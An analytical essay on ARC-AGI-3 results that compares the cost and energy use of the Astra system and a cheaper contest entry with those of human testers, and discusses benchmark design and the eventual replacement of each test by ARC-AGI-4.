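Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize compares this with two human figures. The first is tester pay, which was $115 for a 90-minute session with about nine attempted games, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. The second is the price of the energy a tester's brain uses in ten minutes. At 20 watts, that is 3.3 watt-hours, which would cost $0.00067 as electricity.

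Astra therefore cost 27 times as much as a tester, or about 500,000 times as much as the electricity needed to power a tester's brain. The second ratio compares OpenAI's full price with the cost of electricity alone, because OpenAI doesn't publish how much electricity the games used. If electricity made up a tenth of the price, in line with the 5 to 13% that Epoch AI's figures imply for training Grok 4, each game would have used about 170 kilowatt-hours, roughly 50,000 times as much energy as the brain.

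The first ratio is also too high if the aim is to finish games. Astra finished nearly all of them, but people finished the public games in only 42% of their attempts. At that rate, each finished game would cost about $30 in fees plus the $5 bonus, so Astra was about ten times as expensive. People would probably finish fewer of the harder hidden games, which would narrow the difference further.

A contest entry suggests that a system can play reasonably well at much lower cost than Astra. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model with 176 billion weights, which the team pruned and compressed to fit on one graphics card. The system tests ideas about a game by making short bursts of moves, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. In nine hours on that card, it scored 75.56% on the contest's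 public leaderboard.

A card of this type draws at most 600 watts, so it used no more than about 5.4 kilowatt-hours during the run, which would cost about a dollar. If the run covered 55 games, that is roughly 100 watt-hours per game, or 30 times what a brain uses in ten minutes. This leaves out cooling, the rest of the computer and the model's training. The system was also made for this contest, and one of the team's selected entries switched after six hours to weights that had extra training by trial and error. But for this one task, the energy needed to run the system may be closer to tens of times what a brain uses than to tens of thousands of times.

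### Why moves fell and cost did not

The cost of a game is roughly the number of moves, times the computing per move, times the price of computing. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends only on the number of moves, so developers who want a high score have reason to use more computing whenever it saves moves.

The testers faced the opposite incentive. They earned $5 for each game they solved within a limited session, and moves were free, so pressing a key to see what happened made more sense than working it out first. The typical attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Some testers restarted levels to find a shorter solution, but this earned them nothing extra. Their median move count is therefore a fair record of how people play under those conditions, though it probably overstates how many moves they need. It would be useful to test people who are charged a dollar per move and given unlimited time to think, which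 is closer to the model's situation.

Each move also takes a model far more processing than it takes a person. A person can take in a coloured grid at a glance, but a language model has to process thousands of cells as text, then reprocess many of them as the record grows. This may explain why more reasoning often saved money. With the adapter, Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332, while its run with no reasoning effort cost $23,457, presumably because better plans needed fewer moves.

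ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against its cost and describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". By that standard, Astra now uses one resource more efficiently than people do but remains much less efficient with others. Because neither result can substitute for the other, it matters which kind of efficiency someone means when they say that a gap has closed.

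### What the foundation had expected

Before launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, because an AI might eventually solve the games but would need far more exploration. Programs that try moves more or less at random still need far more exploration than people. But the leading models either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, played about as efficiently as people.

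So models became efficient at the games as they learned to solve them. Progress towards human efficiency was faster and less gradual than someone might have predicted from the March scores.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. Unlike much of the real world, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a small set of controls. In July, when the scores were still low, The Algorithmic Bridge had similarly argued that there can be no general intelligence until models have mastered every version of ARC-AGI, and that even then we might have to wait.

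The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it was not changing the rules when a system learned the games in fewer moves than people and it said that this wasn't enough. Its response can look like a retreat because *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* had opened by saying that general intelligence will be here when a system can learn like a human, and had offered the test data as the "receipt" showing that it wasn't here yet.

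The two positions are also logically compatible. If general intelligence means learning any skill as efficiently as a person, then a system lacks it if people learn even one skill much faster, but matching people on one skill doesn't show that the system can match them on the rest. A low score from a harness that deletes the model's thoughts, however, doesn't show what the model can learn. The argument also doesn't imply that a score of 1% is further from general intelligence than a score of 60%.

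### Replacing each beaten test

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3's result. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about one year, since The Decoder was describing both as effectively saturated by March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. Paktechstan reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. In September the foundation was also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself.

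There is a good case for replacing tests in this way, because once every leading model scores above 97%, a benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish them or find what they still can't do. In the article on o3, Chollet also wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Applying that criterion requires making new tests, so a beaten benchmark is one step in a longer experiment. The interesting result is whether the designers can keep finding such tasks and how hard they have to look.

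The first scores on a new test are a poor measure of how far models are from general intelligence, because designers choose tasks that current models fail. Models can therefore start near zero on each new test, however much they have improved since the last one. The scores below 1% in March were partly a result of this selection, and low scores on ARC-AGI-4 would be too.

How long each test lasts is less affected by this, but is hard to interpret. The later tests lasted less time, possibly because designers are running out of things that people do easily and models can't. Laboratories may also be working harder on each new benchmark, or the later tests may have examined abilities that developers were already improving for other reasons, such as the long memory that programming agents need. Three tests from one organisation are too few to show which explanation is right.

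ARC-AGI-4 may also change the comparison with people. The foundation was able to recruit passers-by for ARC-AGI-3 because finishing a small game is an ordinary ability, but having a new idea on request within a 90-minute session may not be. If most testers fail, the benchmark would compare AI with unusually inventive people, and a low score would no longer count against general intelligence in the sense the foundation has used so far. If most succeed, the designers will have found a kind of everyday invention that current models lack, which would be useful to know even after a year in which models proved several famous theorems.
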